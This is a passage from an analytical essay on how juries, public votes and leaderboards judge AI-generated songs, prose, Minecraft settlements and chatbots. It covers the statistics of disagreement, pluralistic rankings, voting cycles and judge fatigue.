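The jury's favourite came second in both years. Auditory Nerve had the lowest jury score of the ten finalists in 2025 but finished third. The jury and the audience also had different favourites in 2021, and in 2022 the audience's favourite came second, according to the AI Song Contest. Eurovision's juries and public are similarly split. Carniel (2026) reports that in 2026 they agreed on the winner for the first time since 2017.

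The jury and the public answered different questions in the AI Song Contest, so the results are not a clean test of expert taste against public taste. A juror could think a song dull and still give it full marks for its use of AI. The difference remained in the 2025 contest, for which AI Song Contest's *Call for Participation* said the jury would assess each team's workflow, ethical and cultural choices, and use of training data as well as the song. AI Song Contest's *Our Values* describes this as judging the whole process behind a song.

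One good argument for a jury is that listeners can't hear where a song's training data came from. The argument is even stronger under the AI Song Contest's 2026 rules, which disqualify any song whose only human input was prompting. If the top songs tie, the one the jury ranked higher wins.

### Fans who vote for one song

In 2020, 67% of the 3,826 public voters rated only one song. These one-time voters gave it a perfect score 69% of the time, compared with 8% for other voters. Burgoyne and Koops call this the groupie effect. One-time voters supplied 45% of the winner's votes but only 2% of the last-placed song's.

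The researchers separated good songs from generous voters with a Rasch model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model designed for marks. Suppose a voter is hesitating between two neighbouring marks on one criterion. In its simplest form, the model gives the odds of choosing the higher mark as

odds = e^(quality of the song − difficulty of the step − severity of the voter)

For a song of quality 1 and a step of difficulty 0, a strict voter with severity 1 has odds of 1, or a 50% chance, of giving the higher mark. A lenient voter with severity −1 has odds of about 7.4, or an 88% chance. Voters who give only perfect marks look extremely lenient, so their votes provide almost no information about the song.

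The contest measured the songs well by this method, with a reliability of 0.90, meaning that about 90% of the variation in the estimated qualities reflected real differences between songs. Removing the 1,805 voters who gave only perfect marks or only zeros left the estimates almost unchanged. The jury was better than the public at telling the best songs apart, but the top three or four were still statistically indistinguishable. Burgoyne and Koops conclude that fans did not change the order at the top. That seems right, but the official margin was only 0.4 points, and another set of voters could easily have reversed it.

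The official scores were raw averages, without the model's protection. Burgoyne and Koops suggest discarding voters who give only perfect marks or only zeros, or publishing the model's scores instead. They advise against making everyone rate several songs, because the extra ratings may be insincere. The following year, researchers at the University of Amsterdam (2021) calculated unofficial scores that estimated how each song would have done if every voter had rated every song. These adjusted scores were closer to the jury's than the raw ones, so some of the gap between jury and public seems to come from which voters chose to rate which songs.

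### Equal weights and equal influence

The jury and the public each count for 50%, but the side whose scores vary more has more influence on the final ranking. In 2025 the standard deviation of the finalists' scores was 1.39 points for the public and 1.01 for the jury. Rescaling both sets of scores to the same spread would have put Nikki first instead of Genealogy. Adding each song's two rankings would also have made Nikki the winner and dropped Auditory Nerve from third to joint fifth.

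The imbalance was reversed in 2020, when the jury's scores had a spread of 2.84 and the public's had a spread of 1.87, although Uncanny Valley would still have won on rescaled scores. An organiser who promises equal weights should rescale both sets of scores, as BASALT's organisers did with their four tasks, or use ranks, as Eurovision does. Ranks limit the influence of extreme marks but discard how far ahead the favourite was.

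### Trained writers and ordinary readers

To compare experts and the public fairly, both groups must judge the same work by the same question. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this for literary prose. Writers trained in leading US creative writing programmes and three AI models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers from both groups compared a human excerpt with an AI one, without being told which was which, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was the better piece of writing.

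The readers were 28 of the trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 people with a college education, recruited through the survey site Prolific. Together they made 10,920 judgments. The AI excerpts came in two versions. For the first, the models received the same instructions as the human writers. For the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

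| Readers and AI version | Chose AI for quality | Chose AI for style | Agreement on quality | Agreement on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, prompted AI | 27% | 29% | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| General readers, prompted AI | 57% | 51% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Trained writers, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 74% | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| General readers, fine-tuned AI | 70% | 80% | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The percentages for prompted AI follow from the published odds ratios. For example, the 27% in the first row corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.13. The odds ratios look more dramatic because the study divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which in a choice between two gives the square of the ordinary odds.

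With prompted AI, a jury and a public vote would have picked opposite winners on quality. The trained writers clearly preferred the human excerpts, while the general readers leaned towards the AI ones. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, the general readers by a wider margin. So the trained writers' first verdict applied to prompted AI and did not show that AI can't write good literary prose.

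The agreement figures are corrected for chance, so 0 means readers agreed no more often than they would have by guessing. If both excerpts are equally popular overall, 0.41 means two readers pick the same one about 70% of the time, and 0.08 means about 54%. The trained writers agreed more about quality after fine-tuning, but slightly less about style.

A public vote can still be useful when agreement is low. Thousands of judgments can establish that 57% of readers prefer something, even if two readers chosen at random often disagree. The general readers' average preference on quality was measured more precisely than the trained writers'. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 59%, while the trained writers' runs from 20% to 35% because there were so few of them.

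High agreement doesn't make the experts right, either. They had similar training and may have learned to dislike the same things. They had also written the human excerpts, so they were judging work by people much like them. A better panel would include critics, editors and writers without the degree. High expert agreement isn't limited to prose. The specialists who judged Chinese paintings for Zhao and colleagues in 2026 also agreed well, but no ordinary viewers were asked to judge the same paintings.

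### Small panels and overlapping criteria

GDMC's panels had 8, 11 and 8 judges in its first three years, according to *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* (2021). Suppose one judge's final score for an entry typically differs by 1.5 points from a very large panel's average. The average of eight judges then has an uncertainty of 1.5 / √8, or 0.53, and the gap between two entries has an uncertainty of about 0.75. The 2024 winner's lead of 1.10 points would be fairly convincing, but the 0.24 between second and third place would mean very little. The real uncertainty in the gap may be smaller, because a strict judge marks every entry down, and this cancels out when entries are compared.

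Scores on the four criteria are also not independent of each other. Across the five entries in 2024, narrative scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with both functionality and aesthetics, and 0.55 with adaptability. Good settlements may be good in most ways, or judges who like a settlement may mark it up on everything, or both. An organiser could separate these explanations by having different judges score different criteria.

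Judges also use criteria that nobody wrote down. In *An Examination of the Hidden Judging Criteria*, Hervé, Salge and Warpefelt studied the comments GDMC judges left from 2018 to 2020 and found that, among other things, the judges valued how usable the settlement was. Organisers can use such comments to revise the official criteria. Burgoyne and Koops found a different problem in the song contest, where jurors treated the three-point diversity scale as little more than a yes-or-no question.

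Scores per criterion are still worth publishing. They show that PanderWorld and Niels-NTG lost most of their points on adaptability, and a reader who cares little about terrain can see that both were close to the runner-up on the other three criteria.

### Knowing that a work is AI-made

A juror who knows that AI wrote a poem may mark it down for that reason alone or be more impressed than it deserves. Contests usually hide entrants' names to prevent this, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did, but readers can still guess. Software for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, trained writers were less likely to choose those the detector rated as more machine-made, while general readers' choices depended much less on this.

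The trained writers may have disliked the prose itself, or they may have recognised it as AI and objected to that. Measurable features of the writing, mainly the density of clichés, explained 16.4% of the penalty before fine-tuning. The rest could be due to subtler faults in the prose, to readers' suspicion that it was AI, or to both. Researchers could test this by showing different readers the same excerpt, labelled "AI", labelled "human" or unlabelled at random. Any difference in the verdicts would come from the label.

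The AI Song Contest can't hide how its entries were made, because its jury has to assess the process. Everyone knows that all the songs involve AI, so that fact alone can't favour one over another, although the amount of AI can. To address this, jurors could score the recording before they read how the team made it, and the organisers could then publish the musical score and the process score separately.

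AI-generated work can succeed with a wider audience. In November 2026 an AI-generated ballad beat K-pop groups to first place on a music programme of the South Korean broadcaster SBS (The Korea Daily, *AI Ballad — Beats K-pop Idols to Win Music Show First Place*, 2026). It is harder to say how much the song's AI origin helped or hurt, since there was no identical song with a human singer to compare it with.

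### When novelty wears off

A jury that rewards surprise may be rewarding a quality that fades with familiarity. PanderWorld's underground pandas followed two panda settlements by the same team, in 2022 and 2023, and a judge who had seen those would presumably find the third less surprising than a newcomer would. A panel with both experienced and new judges, like GDMC's, partly offsets this effect.

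Repetition is a greater danger with AI because one system can produce thousands of works. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research finding that stories written with AI's help are less varied as a group. Even a skilled reader can't notice this by comparing two excerpts, since a twist that seems fresh in one story may appear in the system's next fifty. Of these contests, GDMC handles the problem best, by showing judges several settlements by the same program. A fiction contest could similarly ask for five stories from each system and have judges read all five before scoring.

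### Whose taste should decide

An experiment could settle part of the argument. A jury and a large public panel would judge the same works blind, answer the same question, and judge the works again six months later. If the public's second verdict moved towards the jury's first, the jurors had noticed something that other people needed time to appreciate, and it would make sense to trust them with new work. If the jurors' verdict moved towards the public's, or neither group's verdict moved, that argument for juries would be much weaker. The experiment could also test whether experts from different traditions agree with one another, because if they don't, the choice of jurors largely decides the winner.

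Neither experiment could show whose taste the prize should reflect. A publisher who wants to sell books has good reason to follow the public, while a conservatoire may want to reward songs that most listeners don't enjoy yet. Burgoyne and Koops similarly say that statistics could show how reliable the votes in their own contest were, but not how to reconcile a popularity contest with the wish to measure quality. An organiser has to decide whose taste to follow before the contest starts. Publishing the jury's and the public's results separately, alongside any combined score, lets readers who would have chosen differently see which entry won by the measure they prefer.

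## The case against a single ranking

Once an organiser has decided whose taste should count, they still have to decide whether to combine those people's verdicts into one list. Critics of single rankings argue that when judges want different things, one number per entry describes an average judge who may not exist. How serious this is depends on why judges disagree, because averaging works well for removing mistakes but badly for combining different preferences.

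### Why judges disagree

Two judges may choose different answers because one misread something, the instructions were unclear, they have different uses in mind, or they hold different values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the first two causes noise, which an organiser can reduce by fixing the task. It treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal, and recommends recording it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that the causes can combine, since an ambiguous sentence may divide people according to their backgrounds.

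Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for common causes of disagreement in two collections of judgments about chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four judges each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Judges disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which they had at most slight preferences. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

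| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one chatbot wrote 356 words and the other 53, and a judge could sensibly prefer either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preference rather than judges' errors. That is probably right, but their method doesn't detect carelessness well. They inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the chatbots' answers, so a careless vote on a pair that also differed in length would look like a difference of taste.

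Some votes seem arbitrary. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 135,634 Arena judgments from 2025 and found over 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". For these, voters picked a winner 79% of the time, although the two replies were often nearly the same.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be misleading, because two judges who both nearly always pick the same entry will agree often even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

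kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each kept their usual share of votes for A and B but gave them out at random. In this invented example, two judges make 100 comparisons in each of two contests:

| | Close contest | One-sided contest |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose A | 43 | 83 |
| Both chose B | 43 | 3 |
| They chose differently | 14 | 14 |
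| Raw agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.22 |

In the one-sided contest, each judge chose A 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The judges' actual agreement was only four points higher, out of a possible 18, which gives a kappa of about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref's judges and 0.389 for HelpSteer2's, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers who classified the causes of disagreement agreed only moderately themselves, at 0.59 and 0.58.

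A low kappa doesn't show whether the judging was bad. Suppose 70% of votes on a pair go to A. Every judge might find the answers hard to tell apart and vote for A with a probability of 70%, or 70% of judges might firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. In both cases, two judges chosen at random would agree 58% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa would be 0. Only showing the same judges the pair again would distinguish the two cases. Unsure judges would repeat their verdict 58% of the time, while firm judges would always repeat theirs.

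### Separating mistakes from real differences

Asking judges for reasons is another way to tell real disagreement from mistakes. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes VariErrNLI, a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, on about 500 items. Each wrote a one-sentence reason for every label they chose. In a second round, all four checked whether each reason, including their own, supported its label. A minority label is a real difference of interpretation if the others accept the reason for it, and a mistake if even the person who wrote the reason rejects it. An organiser who already collects written reasons, as BASALT did, could add this second round for a sample of comparisons.

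Comparing the answers of several AI models is a cheaper way to find ambiguous items. Across 14 studies in which people labelled texts, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that AI models disagreed with people, and with each other, mainly on the texts that had also divided people. If several models disagree about an item, its wording or the instructions are worth checking before the organiser blames the judges.

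Experts can also disagree consistently. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on three experts who rated AI responses about mental health. One was much stricter than the others, and they differed in what they thought they were rating. One expert's scores for empathy and for keeping proper boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, while another's had a correlation of only 0.05. More careful reading would not remove that difference. In creative writing, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that one judge favoured reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most qualities, while another preferred the versions that don't reason before answering.

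Studies of a few judges can't show how divided the public is. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 chatbots, with similar numbers of comparisons from each of 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 54. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

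Some of this movement must be noise, since the data can't separate many of the lower-ranked chatbots. But noise should affect all three kinds of group about equally, so the larger effect of age is probably real. The researchers work for the survey site Prolific, which benefits if careful sampling matters.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used nationally representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in all. Participants chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as religious or secular comfort after a loss. People within each country differed widely, but their overall positions formed one broad cluster around the balanced answers and not two opposing camps. (Averaging each person's choices over many questions pulls people towards the middle, so they may be more divided on any single question.)

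The same researchers found that nearly all of the 21 AI models they tested, answering in English, leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. The models' range covered only 41% of people's positions. A contest can't show that people want something no entry offers, however the organiser counts the votes. Asking people directly avoids this limit. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) uses a survey in which 1,500 people described in their own words how an AI should behave. Their answers averaged only 40 words, though, and probably show what came to mind first.

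### When the average hides everyone's favourite

Suppose three chatbots are equally accurate, but one writes short answers, one medium and one long. Sixty percent of the judges like the short answers best and 40% like the long ones best, but both groups like the medium answers almost as much as their favourite.

| Comparison | Judges who like short answers (60%) | Judges who like long answers (40%) | All judges |
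|---|---|---|---|
| Short beats medium | 55% | 10% | 37% |
| Long beats medium | 10% | 55% | 28% |
| Short beats long | 90% | 10% | 58% |

With equal numbers of votes on each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the medium chatbot first, 97 Elo points ahead of the short one, which is 61 points ahead of the long one. The medium chatbot is neither group's favourite. It is a good choice for a company that must pick one chatbot for all its staff, but people choosing for themselves would do slightly better with their own group's favourite.

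*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the loss is much larger. Judges vote on six entries, a to f, and each judge votes consistently. In one population, 60% of people rank the entries a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, ten equal groups each rank them differently, with the orders chosen so that every pair splits 60–40 in the same direction as before. Each pair's vote shares are the same in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f in both.

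Now suppose everyone tries the top three. In the first population, 40% of people are offered the three entries they like least. In the second, each person finds their favourite among the three. Collecting more unlinked votes can't distinguish the two populations. An organiser would need to link several votes from each person. Arena's public votes can't be linked this way because, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes, the data do not identify the voters.

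### A ranking that leaves room for minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. The top k places pass if no entry outside them is preferred to all k by more than 1/k of the people. In the divided population, the top two pass because 40% prefer f to both and the limit is 50%. The top three fail because the same 40% prefer f to all three and the limit is now 33%. Replacing c with f fixes this, since everyone then has their favourite in the top three.

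They also describe ways to build a ranking that aims to pass at every length. The simpler one works like this:

1. Ask a sample of people to compare several entries each.
2. Draw up a shortlist that is fair to these people, and take from it the entry that leaves the fewest of them unsatisfied.
3. Set aside the people who like that entry well enough compared with the rest of the shortlist.
4. Repeat with the people who remain, and rank the entries in the order they were chosen.

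The researchers tested this on simulated users, with 20 chatbots and 20 groups based on the rankings for different types of Arena prompt. The Bradley–Terry top four and top five failed the test when people within each group had similar tastes, only the top five failed when tastes were more mixed, and nothing failed when tastes were very mixed. Both proposed methods passed in every case.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It covers a more complicated version of the method, and for a single list of k entries it limits the share of unhappy people to roughly 16/k, not 1/k. For a top ten, that limit is 160%, so it guarantees nothing. The case for the method therefore rests on simulations, in which the groups were types of prompt rather than real people with lasting preferences. The method also needs many more comparisons from each person than most visitors to a public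 site make.

### When every entry loses to another

Pairwise votes may not produce a consistent order. Suppose three judges rank the same three entries x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y. Then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two votes to one. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three entries the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, although each pair split 67–33.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found such a cycle in real test results by treating each measure as a voter. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 the fastest and GPT-3.5 the briefest. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The paper found a cycle in 51 of 57 subjects, but it searched many combinations of measures to find one, so an ordinary comparison would produce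 cycles less often.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three entries, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking and also meet three conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the result must put A ahead of B. The order of A and B in the result must depend only on how people order those two. And no one person's ranking may always decide the result regardless of everyone else's.

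Each voting rule therefore has a drawback. The Borda rule averages each entry's position across the judges' rankings. It never produces a cycle, but adding an entry can change the order of the others. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on one history test, with Claude 3 Opus third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

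Ranked Pairs, another rule, accepts results in order from most to least decisive, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. If A beats B with 70% of votes, B beats C with 65% and C beats A with 55%, the rule accepts the first two and ignores the third, so the ranking is A, B, C. An organiser who uses this rule should also publish the ignored result, because the ranking puts A above C even though 55% of voters preferred C to A.

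Majority votes between pairs of answers can't form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) if judges' preferences have enough structure. For example, if each judge has an ideal answer length and likes answers less the further they are from it, the votes always produce a consistent order, provided the number of judges is odd so that no pair ties. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) instead assumes random preferences and proves a lower limit on the chance of a cycle. If three judges each rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is one in 18. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate sets of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%.

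Real voters are closer to the structured case. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) finds that statistical models that allow for cycles predict new results in Arena's votes hardly any better than models that don't. Cycles disprove the idea that a single ranking must always exist, but they are a weak objection to the chatbot rankings people actually use.

### Close relatives and the odds between them

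Bakshi and colleagues found a different fault when they analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. When two entries are versions of the same model, the better one beats the other more often than their scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%.

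The researchers measured this by adding a multiplier to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log odds that A beats B = multiplier × (A's score − B's score)

The multiplier is 1 for unrelated models. It was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 55% to 57% and a predicted 70% to 76%.

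One explanation is that related models share most of their traits. When a judge compares a chatty model with a terse one, a preference for chattiness may outweigh a difference in accuracy. That preference affects two versions of the chatty model equally, so the judge decides between them on the few details that differ. In the newer of two datasets that included the answers, similarity in wording predicted the effect so well that knowing which models were related added little, though in the older dataset it still added something. The votes aren't enough to tell whether the effect arises within each judge's comparison or from differences between judges.

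The size of the effect also depends on how the analyst treats ties. Voters called 44% of contests between versions a tie, compared with 35% of those between unrelated models. The multiplier is 1.37 without ties and 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win, which is how Arena counted them. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, which are also above 1 but less certain.

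Correcting for all this hardly changes the leaderboard. Scores moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and 8 at most, and no two related models swapped places. One reason is that about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the rest have little influence on any model's score. The other is that the multiplier only widens the gap between two related models, without changing which is better.

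The leaderboard is therefore a good guide to the order of the systems but a poor guide to how often a new version would beat the old one, which is often what a developer most wants to know. It is better to compare the two directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within three percentage points, while estimates based on votes against other opponents stayed 2.5 points off no matter how many votes were collected.

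### Rankings that resist near-copies

Near-copies can also change who comes first. Suppose ten companies enter equally good models, so each has a 10% chance of finishing first. If one company enters five copies of its model, its chance rises to five in 14, or 36%. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, call this the lottery-ticket effect. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models rose seven or more places when their makers entered one extra copy, because many models have almost the same score. The effect disappears as the number of votes grows.

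Under a proposed rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, each company lists its own models from best to worst before seeing the results, and no model may score higher than one its maker listed above it. Suppose two identical copies happen to score 1010 and 1030. If the company listed the 1010 copy first, the rule lowers the other copy's score to 1010. If it listed the 1030 copy first, nothing changes. The company's best score is always that of the copy it listed first, so submitting a second copy doesn't give it another chance at a higher score.

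The rule's weakness is that companies may misjudge their own models. If a company lists a poor model first, the rule would lower a better model's score, even with unlimited votes. Hays and colleagues therefore offer a version that ignores the company's order when the votes clearly separate the two models. This version seems best for an organiser, since it corrects scores only when the difference between them could be due to chance.

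When judges disagree, copies of an entry can distort a ranking even with unlimited votes. In the cycle of x, y and z, all three had equal scores. If someone enters a copy of z, y beats both copies and x loses to both, so y moves to the top and x to the bottom, although no judge has changed their mind. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) explains that Ranked Pairs keeps its winner when exact copies enter an ordinary election. But when the researchers added eight copies to a simulated contest between eight AI agents, the rankings generally became less accurate.

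Identical entries are easy to merge before counting, but deciding when two entries are similar enough to merge is harder. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), which studies the related problem of training AI on people's preferences, therefore focuses on approximate copies, such as two answers that differ by a synonym.

### Publishing several rankings

The simplest alternative is to rank the entries separately for each group of judges. This requires asking judges about themselves and recruiting enough from each group. Petrova and colleagues instead give each chatbot one overall score and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. Each adjustment stays close to zero unless the votes support a larger one, which makes extreme results less likely for small groups. The researchers then weight the groups by their share of the population. If a chatbot scores 1100 among young people and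 1040 among everyone else, and young people are half the sample but 30% of the population, its score falls from 1070 to 1058. Weighting corrects only for traits the organiser asked about, which in this study did not include education or income.

Organisers can also rank entries separately for each type of prompt, which needs no personal information. Jung and colleagues had an AI model describe the topic of each Arena prompt, grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters, and arranged these into 53 categories under eight headings, correcting some by hand. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. An overall ranking therefore gives programming far more weight than most users would.

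The researchers then built a leaderboard that lets each user choose the categories and their weights. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes on programming and 45% on writing, while model B wins 50% and 54%. If a user gives programming 80% of the weight and writing 20%, A scores 57% and B scores 51%, so A ranks first. Swapping the weights gives A 48% and B 53%, which puts B first. Ten people who tried the tool used it to examine the rankings more critically, but the study did not test whether they chose better models.

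Dividing the votes among separate rankings makes each ranking less certain. Splitting them into 16 equal parts makes each confidence interval about four times as wide. With 400 clusters, the Arena data contain about 339 votes per cluster to cover the 1,378 possible pairs of 53 models. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* proposes a small portfolio of rankings instead of one ranking or hundreds.

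### Why people still want a summary

People who buy, fund or study AI systems often need a single answer to act on. Hays and colleagues list users choosing a chatbot, organisations making purchases, investors, and researchers looking for promising methods. Few of them have time to choose weights for 53 categories. More rankings also give companies more chances to advertise a first place, and some of those first places will be due to luck.

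An overall ranking can be accurate even when judges disagree. Petrova and colleagues calculated a 95.6% probability that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of their 28 chatbots overall, although it was not first among young Americans. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with ordinary paid judges on the MultiPref answers. On pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two ordinary judges did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups produced the same ranking of the six models.

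That result is less reassuring for longer leaderboards. Changing the judges moved the difference between two models' win rates by about 2.6 percentage points, so models less than about four points apart could easily swap places. Jha estimates that the chance of at least one model changing place is 28% with six models, 86% with ten and over 99.9% with twenty, assuming the models are evenly spaced over the same range. These figures count every swap, including those that matter very little to a buyer, such as one between the ninth- and tenth-best models.

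Counting how often ranks change therefore can't settle the argument, and it would be more useful to measure how much worse off people are when they follow each kind of ranking. An organiser could randomly split the votes for one type of prompt into two halves and use the first to find that category's winner. The second half would show whether judges prefer the category winner to the overall winner. If they do, the single ranking leaves out useful information, but if the category winner does worse, the category ranking has mostly picked up noise. The same test works for groups of judges.

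A trial with real users would be stronger evidence. Researchers could randomly assign people to choose a model using the overall ranking, a ranking for their kind of work, or a ranking with adjustable weights. After a month, each person would compare their chosen model with the other leading models on their own tasks, without knowing which was which. The researchers should report the results for the worst-served group as well as the average, because an average loss of two points could mean that a fifth of users lost ten and everyone else lost nothing.

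## Whether judges stay consistent through long sessions

Every ranking method described so far gives a judge's last verdict of the day the same weight as the first. That may be a mistake if judges get tired. Milani and colleagues report that judges in the 2022 BASALT competition spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons. The busiest judge supplied about a tenth of the answers, which at the average speed would have meant roughly 27 hours of watching Minecraft videos. The totals don't show how much of this any judge did in one sitting.

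People use the word "fatigue" for at least four different problems, which leave different traces in the data:

| Problem | What the judge does | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Falling accuracy | Misses faults they would have noticed earlier | More mistakes on pairs with a clear answer |
| Drifting standards | Becomes stricter or more lenient | Average marks, or the share of "both bad" verdicts, change although the items come in random order |
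| Autopilot | Keeps giving the same answer without deciding | Long runs of one answer, or nearly every vote for one side |
| Influence of the previous item | Judges an item partly by the one before it | Scores correlate with the previous score although the order is random |

A judge can have one of these problems without the others. Someone who gets stricter over an afternoon may still pick the better output in every pair. A judge who always picks the output on the left is consistent, but those choices give no information about which output is better.

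### Measurements from AI judging

Direct measurements from chatbot, speech and translation judging are hard to find, and most are small. In the story comparisons of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, four of the seven judges reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their verdicts and two said "maybe". The judges' pace stayed steady, but they may not have noticed their own lapses. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that the quality of side-by-side chatbot labels fell over long sessions, and fell less under the paper's own labelling method. Only five people used each method, so this is weak evidence.

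*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed record of a simpler task. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. They worked through seven batches between March and May, and their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the students.

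This looks like labeling on autopilot, but there were only three annotators, and the runs are not especially long. Shuffling the finished dataset's labels would produce runs averaging 1.6 labels. A late batch with fewer positive tweets could therefore explain the increase.

The time between the three students' labels for a tweet was the best predictor of their agreement. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled the tweet within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework deadlines spread out the later batches. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but agreement as high as 0.98 raises the possibility that they sometimes worked together.

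Speed was a poor guide to quality. The students' typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but the largest drop came early, while agreement was still high. The translation judges studied by Kocmi and colleagues also sped up, by 0.17 seconds with each passage under ESA and 0.20 seconds under MQM. They may have been learning the job or getting careless.

A medical study separated these explanations. In *Scoring Tools for the Analysis of Infant Respiratory Inductive Plethysmography Signals* (2015), Robles-Rubio, Bertolizio and colleagues had three people classify breathing patterns in long recordings of infants after surgery, with inserted clips whose correct classification the researchers already knew. Two of the scorers were working two to three times as fast by the end, but the accuracy of all three stayed about the same across 42 recordings.

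### Evidence from exams and contests

The largest dataset shows hardly any decline in accuracy. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, analysed 644,670 marks that 1,329 people gave to short answers in US school English tests. Experts had already marked these answers, and the software mixed them in with the ordinary ones. On a scale from 0 to 2, the markers differed from the experts by about 0.16 points on average, and as a group they became neither more nor less accurate over days of work.

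Evening markers were 0.012 points less accurate than day markers, or about one extra one-point error in every 83 answers. Tiredness may not be the reason, because different people worked the evening shift and it was shorter (3.75 hours, compared with 6.5). Palermo measured time in days, so the analysis could have missed a drop in accuracy at the end of each shift. Supervisors also monitored the markers and gave them feedback, which may have prevented a decline that would appear in a less closely managed contest.

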